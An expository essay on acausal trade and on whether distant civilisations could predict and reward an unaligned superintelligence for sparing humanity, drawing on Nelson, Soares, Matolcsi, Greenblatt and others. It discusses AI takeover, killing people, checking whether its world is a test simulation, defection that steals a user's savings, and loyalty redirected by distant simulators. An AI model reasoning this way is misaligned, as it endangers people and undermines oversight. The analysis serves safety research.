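# Whether distant agents can predict a superintelligence's policy well enough to reward it

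## The proposed exchange and what the distant agents must know

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and grew out of an old puzzle about cooperation between players who cannot talk. Since 2007, several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have applied it to a scenario in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, does not share its human creators' goals and takes control of the Earth. They suggest that it might still leave its creators alive if agents in some other possible world would spend resources on its goals in return. No message can pass between the two worlds, so the distant agents and the superintelligence would each have to work out what the other does.

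### Two agents who predict each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander (2018) puts a supercomputer in each room, loaded with a perfect simulation of the other player's brain. Each player can run the simulation to find out whether the opponent would accept a deal to cooperate and stick to it. Each cooperates if the opponent would, and defects otherwise. Both cooperate, and neither has to trust the other because each has seen what the other would do. Agreeing and then backing out at the last moment doesn't help. The reference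 article on acausal trade at LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this discussion, points out that a good enough predictor would foresee that too. Alexander gives little attention to the difficulty that each simulated opponent is also simulating the player who runs the simulation.

Prediction is easier when the players are copies. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) illustrates this with two artificial agents that run identical source code. What one does is strong evidence of what the other does, so each can learn about its partner by considering its own choices. In *Anthropic decision theory*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) shows that agents who know they are identical also know they will decide alike, but that if they differ, they can disagree about who should get most of the gains and then have to negotiate.

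The LessWrong article uses "acausal trade" only for something more demanding than cooperation between copies. The partners need not be alike or share any goal, and neither may have direct evidence that the other exists. An AI that wants paperclips (the standard example of an unintended goal) and a civilisation that wants people to live are such partners, and neither can learn much about the other by introspection.

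### An AI that might spare its creators

Suppose an AI has taken power in one world and must decide whether to spare its creators, which means leaving them alive and free on their planet. The rewarders are agents elsewhere who would spend resources on the AI's goals if they predict that it spares its creators. Nick Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* lists reasons to think that other advanced civilisations exist. Space may be infinite, or large enough that many civilisations are likely. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict a vast number of other universes. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The branches matter most here, since some of them may contain a humanity that started from the same position and succeeded in building an AI that shares its goals.

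Both sides could gain from such an exchange because one planet is a tiny part of what either controls. In Alexander's version, a superintelligence with a use for paperclips leaves a small, undeveloped civilisation alone, and in return a benevolent superintelligence in another universe turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. The benevolent one loses little by giving up one star, especially if each further star is worth less to it than the one before.

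The AI has a reason to spare anyone only if the reward depends on its doing so. Rewarders who would reward every AI out of kindness, or who would reward none, give it no such reason. The incentive therefore depends on the rewarders' discrimination, which is the chance that they reward the AI if it spares people minus the chance that they reward it if it does not. How large this difference must be depends on how much the AI gives up by sparing people and how much the rewarders offer.

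Since the rewarders cannot watch the AI, they respond to a prediction of its policy. A policy is a rule for what an agent would do in each situation it might face, including situations that never occur. For example, an AI could have the policy "Spare the creators if someone elsewhere would reward me for doing so, and otherwise use the planet" even if it never meets a rewarder. The rewarders may be able to predict a policy without predicting everything about the agent. Nate Soares, in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, imagines a predictor who cannot foresee what a person will draw on a sheet of paper but can easily foresee how the same person will decide a simple, abstract problem. If the choice to spare the creators is simple in that sense, the rewarders can do without most of the detail of the AI's mind, but not if the choice depends on some accident in the AI's train of thought.

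The terms also depend on measure, the weight a possible world or quantum branch carries when someone adds up outcomes across worlds. For a quantum branch, the usual weight is the squared size of its amplitude. Alexander describes another scheme, which covers all mathematically possible universes and gives simpler ones more weight. Suppose the worlds in which the AI rules have nine times the measure of those in which the rewarders do, and the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, summed over all worlds by measure. Giving up one planet then loses the AI nine times as much as it gains from each planet the rewarders fill with paperclips. Even if the reward tracked the AI's conduct without error, it would have to exceed nine planets for each one the AI gave up.

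### Causal, evidential and updateless reasoning

Whether an AI would take the offer depends on how it reasons about its own choice. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, define the two best-known methods. Evidential reasoning picks the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes, given that one performs it. Causal reasoning does the same while holding fixed everything outside one's control. Sparing the Earth in one world has no effect in another, so a causal reasoner that is sure which world it is in would expect only to lose the use of a planet. An evidential reasoner that cares about what happens in other worlds would treat sparing the Earth as evidence that rewarders who predict well have predicted this choice and rewarded it.

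Updateless reasoning means acting on the policy that would have been best to adopt before learning one's situation. Alexander explains it with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. God says that he tossed a coin and would have paid out $1,000,000 on tails, but only to someone he predicted would hand over $5 on heads. The coin came up heads, and he asks for the $5. Someone who reasons from the present facts keeps the money, because the million is gone either way. An updateless reasoner pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth about half a million dollars. This difference matters for sparing if the AI learns too much before it acts. If an evidential reasoner already knows what the rewarders have done, it learns nothing more about them from its own choice, but an updateless reasoner may spare anyway.

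Philosophers have not settled which method is right. Isaacs and Levinstein question the critics' claim that evidential reasoning is irrational. Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares developed, has been received less favourably. A philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the account is wrong. For the rewarders, though, the correct theory matters less than the one the AI follows, and they cannot infer that from its success. An agent that reasons acausally does best by its own way of calculating expected value, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* observes that this does not mean such agents acquire more resources or that selection favours them. An AI powerful enough to seize a planet may therefore still be a causal reasoner.

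Most proposals in the literature avoid the dispute by supposing that the rewarders build simulated worlds and that the AI cannot tell whether it lives in one. Sparing may then bring about the reward in the ordinary causal way.

### From Nelson's deterrence problem to Matolcsi's offer

The earliest mention of this idea that David Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 message board in 2007 (*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, 2024). In blog posts up to *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson (2007) asked how people could persuade a rogue AI to let them live when they have no power over it, which he called the AI Deterrence Problem. His answer was to convince the AI that it may be living in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of humanity, who will reward kindness and punish cruelty. Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would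 accept this reasoning in their own lives, but he thought an AI might.

A technical draft on the same blog shows how little belief the argument needs. In its example, a coin toss decides whether Alice builds a friendly AI or Bob mistakenly builds one that cares only about its own reward. Alice promises beforehand that, if she wins, her AI will create a copy of Bob's, feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and shut it off unless it leaves people their autonomy. Once Bob's AI exists, it cannot tell who won. Nelson sets the value of seizing everything at 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice did, and the value of sparing people at 0.999 in either case. Sparing them is then the better choice if the AI assigns a probability of more than one in a thousand to Alice having won. Nelson also saw that each AI had to be able to predict the other. Bob's AI treats any future it cannot compute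 as worth no reward, so Alice's AI would have to remain predictable to it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named the idea "anthropic capture". The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines this as a control method in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. The forum's *Capability control method* classes it as an incentive method, meaning one that influences an AI's behavior without changing its goals. Alexander's 2018 essay extended the exchange to superintelligences that bargain across universes.

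Soares wrote the best-known attack in 2022. He argued that decision theory would not save people who had built an unfriendly AI, and that clever arguments about simulations would not fool a superintelligence into submission. According to Matolcsi, Soares grudgingly conceded in the comments that a trade with branches where humanity succeeds might work. He then raised three doubts: that those branches may have too little measure to reward the AI, that the survivors would struggle to find out what had killed their counterparts and what it wanted, and that they might prefer to spend their resources on something else.

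Matolcsi's reply is the most concrete proposal so far. A humanity that succeeds would use a small part of its resources to run many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations need only deceive a young AI that is just capable enough to take power and has not yet built far more capable successors. The rewarders watch what such an AI does once it takes over a simulated world. To earn the reward, it must stop other dangerous AIs from arising, leave the humans unharmed, and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, all before it becomes able to check whether its world is real. An AI that complies receives ten planets in the real universe to use for its own goals, with a few restrictions. One that harms the humans, or first tries to test whether it is in a simulation, can expect at best a server to run on.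 A young AI in an unsimulated world can't tell the difference, so it must weigh the possible loss of one planet against the possible gain of ten.

Matolcsi regards this as basically acausal trade, described in a less confusing way. He also thinks that it removes Soares's difficulty about guessing an AI's goals, because the rewarders can observe the AI in a simulation. This seems to remove only part of the difficulty. The rewarders can watch how a simulated AI behaves instead of predicting it, but they must still predict what kinds of AI there are in order to choose which ones to simulate. If the minds they simulate are unlike those that seize power in the failed worlds, the real AI has no particular reason to suspect that it is one of the simulated ones.

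### Four tasks of prediction

The rewarders must find out which AIs arise, what those AIs want, whether they would spare their creators if rewarded for it, and whether they foresee the reward. These questions require different kinds of knowledge, and the rewarders must answer all four correctly.

Working out which AIs arise depends partly on history. A civilisation that has safely survived the invention of superintelligence knows what it nearly built, and can try to work out what slightly less careful or less lucky versions of itself would have built, though it cannot observe them. The LessWrong article expects a trader in this position to divide its favours among possible partners in proportion to the probability that each exists, so resources set aside for AIs that never arise contribute nothing to the trade.

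The rewarders must also know what the AI wants, so that they can offer something it values. Soares gives the example of an AI that values giant gold obelisks and has no use for paperclips. Planets that the AI may use as it pleases could reward many different goals, but Matolcsi lists exceptions. Some AIs might want things that the rewarders could not decently allow even on one planet. Others might have goals about the particular humans in their own world, which no planet elsewhere can satisfy. An AI that cares only about its own survival would get little from extra land, so Matolcsi would offer it a better chance of staying switched on.

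Knowing an AI's goals does not reveal whether it would accept an offer that serves them. Nelson listed kinds of AI that no such offer could influence. One destroys the world before it considers simulations. Another has a built-in axiom that its world is real, perhaps because its programmers believed this of their own world. A third aims never to be manipulated by reward or punishment, even where giving in would serve its other goals. Any of the three might want paperclips, as might an AI that would comply. To tell them apart, the rewarders can run a copy of the AI through the situation, or they can hope that its policy is legible, meaning that they can work it out from the AI's code, training or internal states without running it. If neither works, they might settle for a class forecast, which predicts what share of a kind of AI would spare its creators but not what any individual AI would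 do. It is disputed whether a payment based on such a forecast gives any single AI a reason to comply.

An AI that never thinks of the rewarders cannot act for the sake of their reward, however well they understand the AI. Matolcsi expects a young AI to think of them, because training gives it practice at predicting what people will approve of, and he considers guessing what its simulators would approve of a harder problem of the same sort. He published his proposal partly so that an AI might one day read it and conclude that civilisations like ours make such commitments. But each side's choice depends on its forecast of the other's. If each expects the other to keep its side of the exchange, both can do so, and both forecasts come true. If the AI expects no reward, it takes the planet, and rewarders who foresee this give it nothing, so those forecasts also come true.

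## How accurate the prediction has to be

Rewarders who are often wrong may still give an AI a reason to spare its creators. A simple inequality gives the number of mistakes they can make before the AI loses that reason.

### A condition for sparing

Suppose an AI's goals are linear in resources, so that twice as much matter is worth exactly twice as much to it. It adds up results across worlds, weighting each world by its measure. The AI's worlds have measure m_A and the rewarders' worlds have measure m_B. For simplicity, assume that the AI and the rewarders each control a universe of the same size. The AI gives up a share c of its universe if it spares its creators. To reward the AI, the rewarders use a share R of their universe for its goals. They do this with probability p if the AI spares its creators and q if it does not.

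An AI that spares keeps 1 − c of its own universe and can expect Rp of the rewarders', so its total is m_A(1 − c) + m_B R p. An AI that takes everything can expect m_A + m_B R q. Sparing gives the larger total if

m_B × R × (p − q) > m_A × c

The rewarders' discrimination, p − q, must be greater than (c/R) × (m_A/m_B), where c/R is the cost divided by the payment and m_A/m_B is the ratio of the measures.

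For an evidential reasoner, p and q are the chances of payment given each act, and for an updateless reasoner they are the chances given each policy. For a causal reasoner that knows which world it is in, p and q are equal, so no offer is large enough to change what it does.

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supposed that an AI gives up less than one part in 100 million of its universe by sparing people, and that the rewarders give it one part in a million of theirs. He made the reward generous to avoid a dispute over whether it was enough. Even if the AI gives up the full one part in 100 million, the reward is a hundred times as large. If the rewarders' worlds and the AI's have equal measure, any discrimination above 0.01 is then enough, such as rewarding 52% of the AIs that spare people and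 50% of those that don't. If the rewarders' worlds have a tenth of the measure of the AI's, the discrimination has to exceed 0.1. At a hundredth, the AI only breaks even with perfect predictors, and below that it loses by sparing people.

Soares accepted a version of this condition in the same discussion. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth taking if 1/(X × Y) is more than the AI gives up. This assumes that rewarders never make a mistake. Greenblatt then suggested that evolved life of all kinds might hold 1% of the measure and spend a millionth of its resources on rescuing others. He thought the resulting one part in 100 million would achieve a lot. But it barely covers what he had assumed the AI would give up, so it leaves almost no room for mistaken forecasts unless the true amount is well below his ceiling.

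R counts only what reaches this particular AI's goals, so rewarders who must divide their resources among many kinds of AI offer each of them less. The formula is only an illustration, and it leaves out rival offers. Soares imagined an AI in another failed world that would make two planets into paperclips if this one made its last planet into staples. An AI with that offer gives up two planets' worth of paperclips by sparing the Earth, so the rewarders have to offer it more. Matolcsi expects few rivals to offer much for the Earth in particular, since few have anything here that they want to protect.

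### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person gets the contents of an opaque box and may also take a thousand dollars from a transparent one. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a predictor foresaw that the person would leave the thousand, and otherwise nothing. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) calculated how accurate the predictor must be for an evidential reasoner to leave the thousand. He averaged the chance of a correct prediction if the person takes the thousand and the chance if the person leaves it. This average must exceed (1 + r)/2, or 50.05%, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

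In Newcomb's problem, let p be the chance of getting the million after leaving the thousand, and q the chance of getting it after taking the thousand. Leaving the thousand has the higher expected payoff when p − q exceeds r, the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger. The predictor is right with chance p about people who leave the thousand and 1 − q about people who take it, so its average reliability across the two groups must exceed (1 + r)/2. The same condition applies to the AI, where r is the ratio of what it gives up to the reward it is offered, each weighted by the measure of the worlds involved. With Greenblatt's figures and equal measures, r is 0.01 and the rewarders need an average reliability above 50.5%. If the rewarders' worlds have a tenth of the measure, r is 0.1 and they need more than 55%.

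Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, because his choice can't change whether the million is there. He also argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it, so the setup suits an exchange between worlds with no common clock.

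Lewis defined reliability by what the person choosing believes. Similarly, the AI acts on its own estimates of p and q, and if it doubts that anyone will reward it, its estimate of the discrimination falls. One reader of Matolcsi's post suggested that a young AI, unable to tell whether people would keep their promise to reward it, might put the chance at one half. If the discrimination would be 0.8 when people kept their promise, the AI would then estimate it at 0.4. With equal measures, that is still forty times the discrimination needed under Greenblatt's figures.

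### Hit rates and wasted payments

A forecaster can be right nearly all the time and still have no discrimination. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 AIs spare their creators. A forecaster who predicts that none will is right 99% of the time. Rewarders who rely on that forecast reward no AIs, so p and q are both zero and no AI gains by sparing its creators. On Lewis's measure, this forecaster scores 50%, because it is right about every AI that refuses and wrong about every one that spares its creators.

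A forecaster who is right 90% of the time about each kind of AI has a lower hit rate but a discrimination of 0.8. Agents who follow this forecaster reward 9 of the 10 AIs that spare and 99 of the 990 that don't. Any AI that understands this has a strong incentive to spare, but 11 of every 12 rewards go to AIs that took everything.

The AI's incentive to spare depends only on the difference between p and q, but the amount the rewarders pay depends on how large each of them is. Suppose that, of another 1,000 AIs, 300 spare because of the offer, 100 would have spared anyway and 600 refuse. Rewarders who pay every AI that spares and 90% of those that refuse make 940 payments. Rewarders who pay 11% of the AIs that spare and 1% of those that refuse make 50. The discrimination is 0.1 in both cases, so AIs with linear goals have the same incentive and the offer saves the same 300 planets. Rewarders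 with poor information therefore do better to pay rarely, and only where the evidence that an AI spares is strongest.

Even rewards to AIs that spare people can be wasted, if those AIs would have spared them anyway. Greenblatt thinks that an AI might leave people alive because it is slightly kind. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post distinguished the resources used to run a simulation from those given as a bribe, and argued that a bribe is worthwhile only to the extent that it changes what the AI does. To avoid this waste, the rewarders would have to know how each AI would act without a reward, which they can't learn just by seeing that it spares people.

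If kind AIs went unrewarded, an AI might gain by being less kind. Matolcsi's plan guards against a similar perverse incentive. If a capable AI in one of his simulations chooses not to scheme and lets its human trainers align it, he would revive the original version and reward it at least as well as an AI that seizes power and then hands it to an aligned successor. Keeping good behavior worthwhile may require rewarding some AIs that would have behaved well anyway.

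### How doubt about the partner shrinks a trade

Stuart Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* (2017) covers a more general form of this problem. He imagines agents in separate rooms who never meet and are not sure that the others exist. Each can act only in its own room, where it may give up some of its utility to increase someone else's. Armstrong sets aside infinite worlds and assumes that a fair deal gives both partners the same benefit. He also rules out bargains behind a veil of ignorance, in which an agent helps others because it might have had their goals.

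In his main example, two agents can help each other. The loss from giving a little more help rises in step with the amount already given, so an agent that gives x units loses x²/2 in total. If both are certain to exist, each gives one unit, loses half a unit, and receives one unit, for a net gain of half a unit. Now suppose that each believes the other exists with probability e. Each stops giving when the loss per extra unit exceeds e, so it gives e units and loses e²/2. It expects to receive e units with probability e, which is worth e², so its expected net gain is e²/2. Halving the probability that the partner exists cuts the gain to a quarter, and at a probability of one in ten the gain is a hundredth of its value under certainty.

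Armstrong calls this the double decrease. Each agent is less likely to receive anything, and also gives less because it expects less in return. Doubts about what the partner wants or whether it will keep the bargain have the same effect.

The AI either spares its creators or doesn't, so growing doubt may leave its choice unchanged for a while and then reverse it. Suppose the rewarders reduce their offer in proportion to the probability that the AI exists, and the AI discounts the offer by the probability that the rewarders exist. With Greenblatt's figures, equal measures and a discrimination of 0.8, the AI still gains by sparing its creators if each side thinks the other has a 50% chance of existing. If each side puts the chance at 10%, the AI expects only 0.8 times what it would give up, so it takes the planet. If only one side put the chance at 10% and the other had no doubt, the AI would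 expect eight times what it would give up.

### What sparing costs the AI

The AI may lose far less than Greenblatt's ceiling by giving up the Earth. According to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the part of the universe still within reach contains at least 10²¹ stars. Even if the Earth were worth as much to the AI as a whole star, the AI would lose at most one part in 10²¹ by giving it up. With equal measures, Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one would require a discrimination above 0.1. For a payment of one part in a million, a discrimination of about 10⁻¹⁵ would be enough.

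But Matolcsi recognises that the AI may lose more from delay. An AI that cared nothing for people might turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes and make it uninhabitable. If it has to spare the Earth and build elsewhere, its probes leave later, and the expansion of space carries some galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi uses Ord's figure of three galaxies lost for each year of delay, about one part in 5 billion of what the AI could reach. Even one year's loss is far more than ten planets.

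The AI could lose more by delaying if other civilisations claim territory first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have reached the Earth by now. He therefore estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its territory, the same figure as Greenblatt's ceiling. This estimate is rough. If aliens at that distance surrounded the AI and expanded as fast as it did, the loss would be about three times as large, because reducing a sphere's radius by a small fraction reduces its volume by about three times that fraction.

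The AI might not lose a full year. Matolcsi thinks a sensible AI would spend some time making sure it could control its probes before launching them, and it could build its factories on Mars. If it cared about the delay, he would find out how much it expected to lose and offer considerably more. He calculates that if the people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them could together cover one part in 100 million. Greenblatt's payment of a millionth would take the shares of about 8,000 people.

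The AI could lose more from risk than from delay. A commenter objected that leaving people alive gives them time to build a hostile AI, and that an AI confined to one solar system for longer is more exposed to disasters such as an asteroid impact. For an AI with linear goals, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad as losing a millionth of its universe. That loss would equal the whole reward Greenblatt describes, so with equal measures even perfect predictors could not persuade the AI to accept the risk. Greenblatt expects the AI to give up much more if the rewarders want to change how it takes power, or if rival AIs make delay dangerous. Matolcsi agrees that a reward would not stop an AI from attacking the United States if that helped it win, though he sees no reason for it to hunt down everyone in Argentina.

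The AI may also be able to earn part of the reward while avoiding most of the delay. It could kill everyone, keep scans of their brains and run the scans later. Matolcsi would give it two planets for this and ten for leaving people physically alive. The eight extra planets are worth far less to a linear AI than a year of expansion, so it would choose the scans unless the rewarders made the difference between the two rewards much larger.

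### When the rewarders' worlds are rare

The ratio of the measures can differ from a person's estimate of humanity's chances. Soares points out that someone can give humanity a 20% chance of building an aligned AI without believing that 20% of quantum branches succeed. Perhaps nearly all branches turn out the same way and the person doesn't know which way. If nearly all fail, the few that succeed have very little measure, and it halves with each even-odds quantum event that would have had to go differently. Soares calculates that after 75 such events, the survivors could barely buy a single star for the failed worlds by giving up everything they own.

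Greenblatt and Matolcsi doubt that failure could be so certain. Greenblatt argues that Soares would hardly work on AI risk unless his life reduced the danger by at least one part in 10 billion. A single quantum event 35 years ago might have decided whether someone like him was born, so at least about one branch in 10 billion should succeed. Greenblatt admits that the argument is messy, since it mixes uncertainty about the facts with the share of branches, and that trade would still be difficult if only one branch in 10 billion succeeded.

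How difficult the prediction is depends on how much the superintelligence gives up by sparing humanity. The table gives the discrimination that the rewarders' predictions must exceed if they give a millionth of their universe as the reward.

| Cost of sparing to the AI | Equal measures | Rewarders have a hundredth of the AI's measure | Rewarders have a ten-billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet, valued as a star | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.00001 |
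| A year's delay, no aliens nearby | 0.0002 | 0.02 | No accuracy is enough |
| A year's delay, aliens 100 million light years away | 0.01 | No accuracy is enough | No accuracy is enough |
| An extra one-in-a-million risk of defeat | No accuracy is enough | No accuracy is enough | No accuracy is enough |

Rewarders in very rare branches could therefore compensate a superintelligence for giving up a planet, but not for a year's delay. Branches that separated from the failed worlds several decades ago should have more measure, because small changes that far back could have produced a different population. Soares agrees that 75 quantum events would very likely have been enough 50 years ago, but adds that survivors in those branches would have many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to care about any one of them.

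## Predicting the AI by running a copy of it

Rewarders who want to know whether an AI would spare its creators can build a copy of it, let the copy take over a simulated world, and see what it does. They don't need a theory of how the AI thinks, but the simulation must be convincing enough that the copy acts as the real AI would. Simulation may also influence the real AI, because an AI that knows about such trials has to consider whether it is in one.

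### The steps of a trial

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, by Matolcsi, proposes a trial of this kind. The rewarders build a society on the verge of creating advanced AI, let its AI take power, and reward the AI only if it spares people and binds itself to keep sparing them.

The payment has to come from outside the simulation. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined making a villain called Dr. Evil cooperate by threatening to torture him if he was in a simulation. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that this threat would not sway an agent that cares only about the real world. An AI that wants real paperclips likewise doesn't care about simulated ones, so it loses nothing it values by sparing a simulated Earth, and it gains ten real planets.

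Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be convincing enough. If they aren't, he would use physical planets where life evolves under fake stars while tiny robots watch. Each trial would use one planet, and an AI that passed would receive ten. These trials would be very slow, though, and because life would evolve afresh on each planet, they would be unlikely to produce any particular AI that the rewarders had in mind.

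The plan is to simulate the AI while it is young, when it is easy to run and would struggle to tell that it is in a simulation. A young AI knows only one planet and runs on human-built computers, so the rewarders have to simulate only the Earth and whatever the AI's instruments can detect beyond it. For an AI that had spread to other stars, they would have to simulate a galaxy, and running its mind might take as much computation as running their own minds.

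The AI must also commit to its policy early. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, because simulators would be unlikely to create a world so large. If it were still free to reconsider, it would then take the Earth, so the plan has it alter its own code beforehand to prevent this. Doing so may be difficult, because the AI has to solve much the same problem that its creators failed to solve, which was how to give a powerful mind lasting goals. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed. He thinks it would have to solve the problem anyway before it could safely build smarter successors.

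Even in Matolcsi's plan, the rewarders predict only the first part of the AI's behavior by running it. To predict the next billion years, they judge from its altered code whether the AI and its successors will keep to the commitment. Matolcsi leaves this judgment to the rewarders' own superintelligences.

### What the copies contribute

Greenblatt doubts that the rewarders need to run the AI. He argues that if the AI reasons evidentially or updatelessly and its goals are roughly linear in resources, an accurate prediction gives it the same incentive however the rewarders arrived at it. Predicting without simulation might also avoid a moral problem, since the copy may be conscious. Matolcsi wants every being in the simulation to end up glad that it exists, and he would prefer to fill the human roles with actors or with figures that aren't conscious. He can't do the same for the AI, because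 if rewarders refused to simulate conscious AIs, a conscious AI in a failed world would know that its world was real.

Greenblatt said that he would probably agree with Matolcsi if the argument worked equally well with predictions that create no "observer moments", or experiences from the AI's point of view. Matolcsi accepted this change provided that the AI reasons updatelessly and that it is possible to predict a complex agent accurately without creating such experiences, but he was unsure of both. Elsewhere in the discussion, he estimated about a 50% chance that the rewarders would need simulations of some kind. He also doubted that accurate predictions would take far fewer resources than simulations, and thought that running the copies would take little compared with the reward.

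Running copies of the AI also changes what the real AI has reason to believe about its surroundings, which a silent calculation may not do. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes this as a danger to AIs built to be helpful. Suppose an AI tries to do what its programmers want, and identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If a distant superintelligence runs enough copies of this AI, the most probable cause of the keystrokes is a simulation, and the AI may start to serve whoever runs the simulation. Yudkowsky expects this to work on an AI that reasons about what causes its observations, believes that distant superintelligences care about its future and choose in something like the updateless way, and has goals that its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect.

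No signal passes between the AI and the superintelligence, so the effect depends entirely on what the AI believes about the superintelligence. Yudkowsky notes that the superintelligence would rather have the AI expect copies than actually make them. But in the discussion under the article on the website Arbital, he argues that an AI able to forecast well enough would recognize the bluff. The superintelligence would then run the copies after all, because simulating an AI that has not yet rapidly improved itself is "extremely cheap". Rewarders have another reason not to bluff, since they learn nothing about the AI from copies they never run.

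Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI should learn from experience that it isn't in a simulation. If it acts a hundred times on the belief that it is in one and is wrong each time, it should stop. He regards giving equal weight to every copy as a serious failure of learning. His remedy would be less effective against Matolcsi's trials, in which nothing unusual happens to a copy until it has taken power, because the AI would remember an uneventful past whether or not it was a copy. Yudkowsky would prefer most AIs not to think about distant superintelligences, but Christiano considers this futile with a sophisticated AI. If designers did manage it, rewarders couldn't influence their AI either.

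### Whether more copies make a difference

Soares argues that the rewarders can't win the AI over simply by running many copies of it if it cares about the whole of reality. He imagines that humanity survives in one quantum branch in a billion and that the survivors run a trillion copies of the AI. An AI that counts copies, weighted by the measure of the worlds they are in, will then think it is a thousand times more likely to be a copy than to be real. An AI that cares about the whole of reality instead compares what it would gain in the survivors' worlds with what it would lose in its own, and the number of copies affects neither. If it gives up one part in 100 million of its universe by sparing people, survivors with a billionth of the measure can't compensate it even with everything they own.

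The same holds for a causal reasoner that wants resources in the real world and is unsure whether it is a copy. Suppose there are N copies for each real AI, again weighted by measure. By sparing people, the AI gains ten planets if it is a copy and loses one if it is real, so sparing them is worthwhile if 10 × N is greater than 1. Only the total number of planets received matters, so a million copies that receive ten planets each have the same effect as one copy that receives ten million.

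Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises expected value, but he isn't sure that the first AI to take power will be one. If the rewarders' worlds have a thousandth of the measure of the AI's, running one copy gives the AI about a 0.1% chance of being in a simulation, and running a million gives it about a 99.9% chance. An AI that disregards remote possibilities might respond only if there are a million copies. Dividing the reward among that many takes almost no extra resources, so Matolcsi would do it as a precaution.

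An AI might instead care about its own experiences and count each copy separately. The number of copies would then matter a lot, but Soares thinks that a sane AI of this kind would see the plan as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi tries to avoid making a threat by ensuring that even an AI that fails the trial is better off for having existed.

One commenter objected that after its victory the AI could run far more copies of its younger self than the rewarders do. A young AI would then probably be in one of those simulations and could take the planet without fear. But the extra copies reduce the probability that the AI is real and the probability that the rewarders are watching by the same factor, so the comparison between ten planets and one doesn't change. To reverse it, the victorious AI would have to reward its copies for taking the planet. Matolcsi similarly says that the rewards take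 up most of the resources.

### A trust game with simulation

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes what happens when a player knows that it may be simulated and acts accordingly. The paper starts with an ordinary two-player game and gives one player an extra option. In exchange for a fixed reduction in its payoff, this player can learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes the best reply. The other player can't tell whether the first has used this option, or at least can't react to it.

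In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, it takes her savings as well as the profit. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed test environment first, and she then trusts it only if it will cooperate. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

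| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the third row, where Alice can simulate Bobble, Bobble does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks away and both get nothing. With simulation available, an arrangement in which Alice always checks and Bobble always cooperates is unstable, because Alice could save the fee by trusting Bobble blindly, and Bobble could then exploit her.

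In one stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable. Simulating the AI always costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 when the AI defects, so she is indifferent between simulating it and trusting it blindly if it defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 for certain if its AI cooperates, but earns $150,000 from defection only if Alice trusts blindly, so Bobble is indifferent between the two if she trusts blindly one time in six. Alice simulates the AI the other five times. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The old outcome, in which Alice expects defection and walks away without simulating the AI, is still stable too.

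A lower simulation fee makes the AI more honest without changing how often Alice checks. At $1,000, the AI defects 1% of the time, and Alice still simulates it five times out of six because that frequency depends only on what Bobble stands to gain. Above $20,000, checking is too expensive to support any cooperation, so Alice declines the deal.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games, simulation makes an outcome that is better for both players possible if it takes few enough resources and the only obstacle to that outcome is that the simulator can't trust the other player. In a game of pure conflict, simulation can help only the simulator. In other games, it can hurt both players. For example, suppose two people are considering starting a business in which one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, the first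 will refuse to go into business. No quick method can determine in general whether simulation will benefit both sides.

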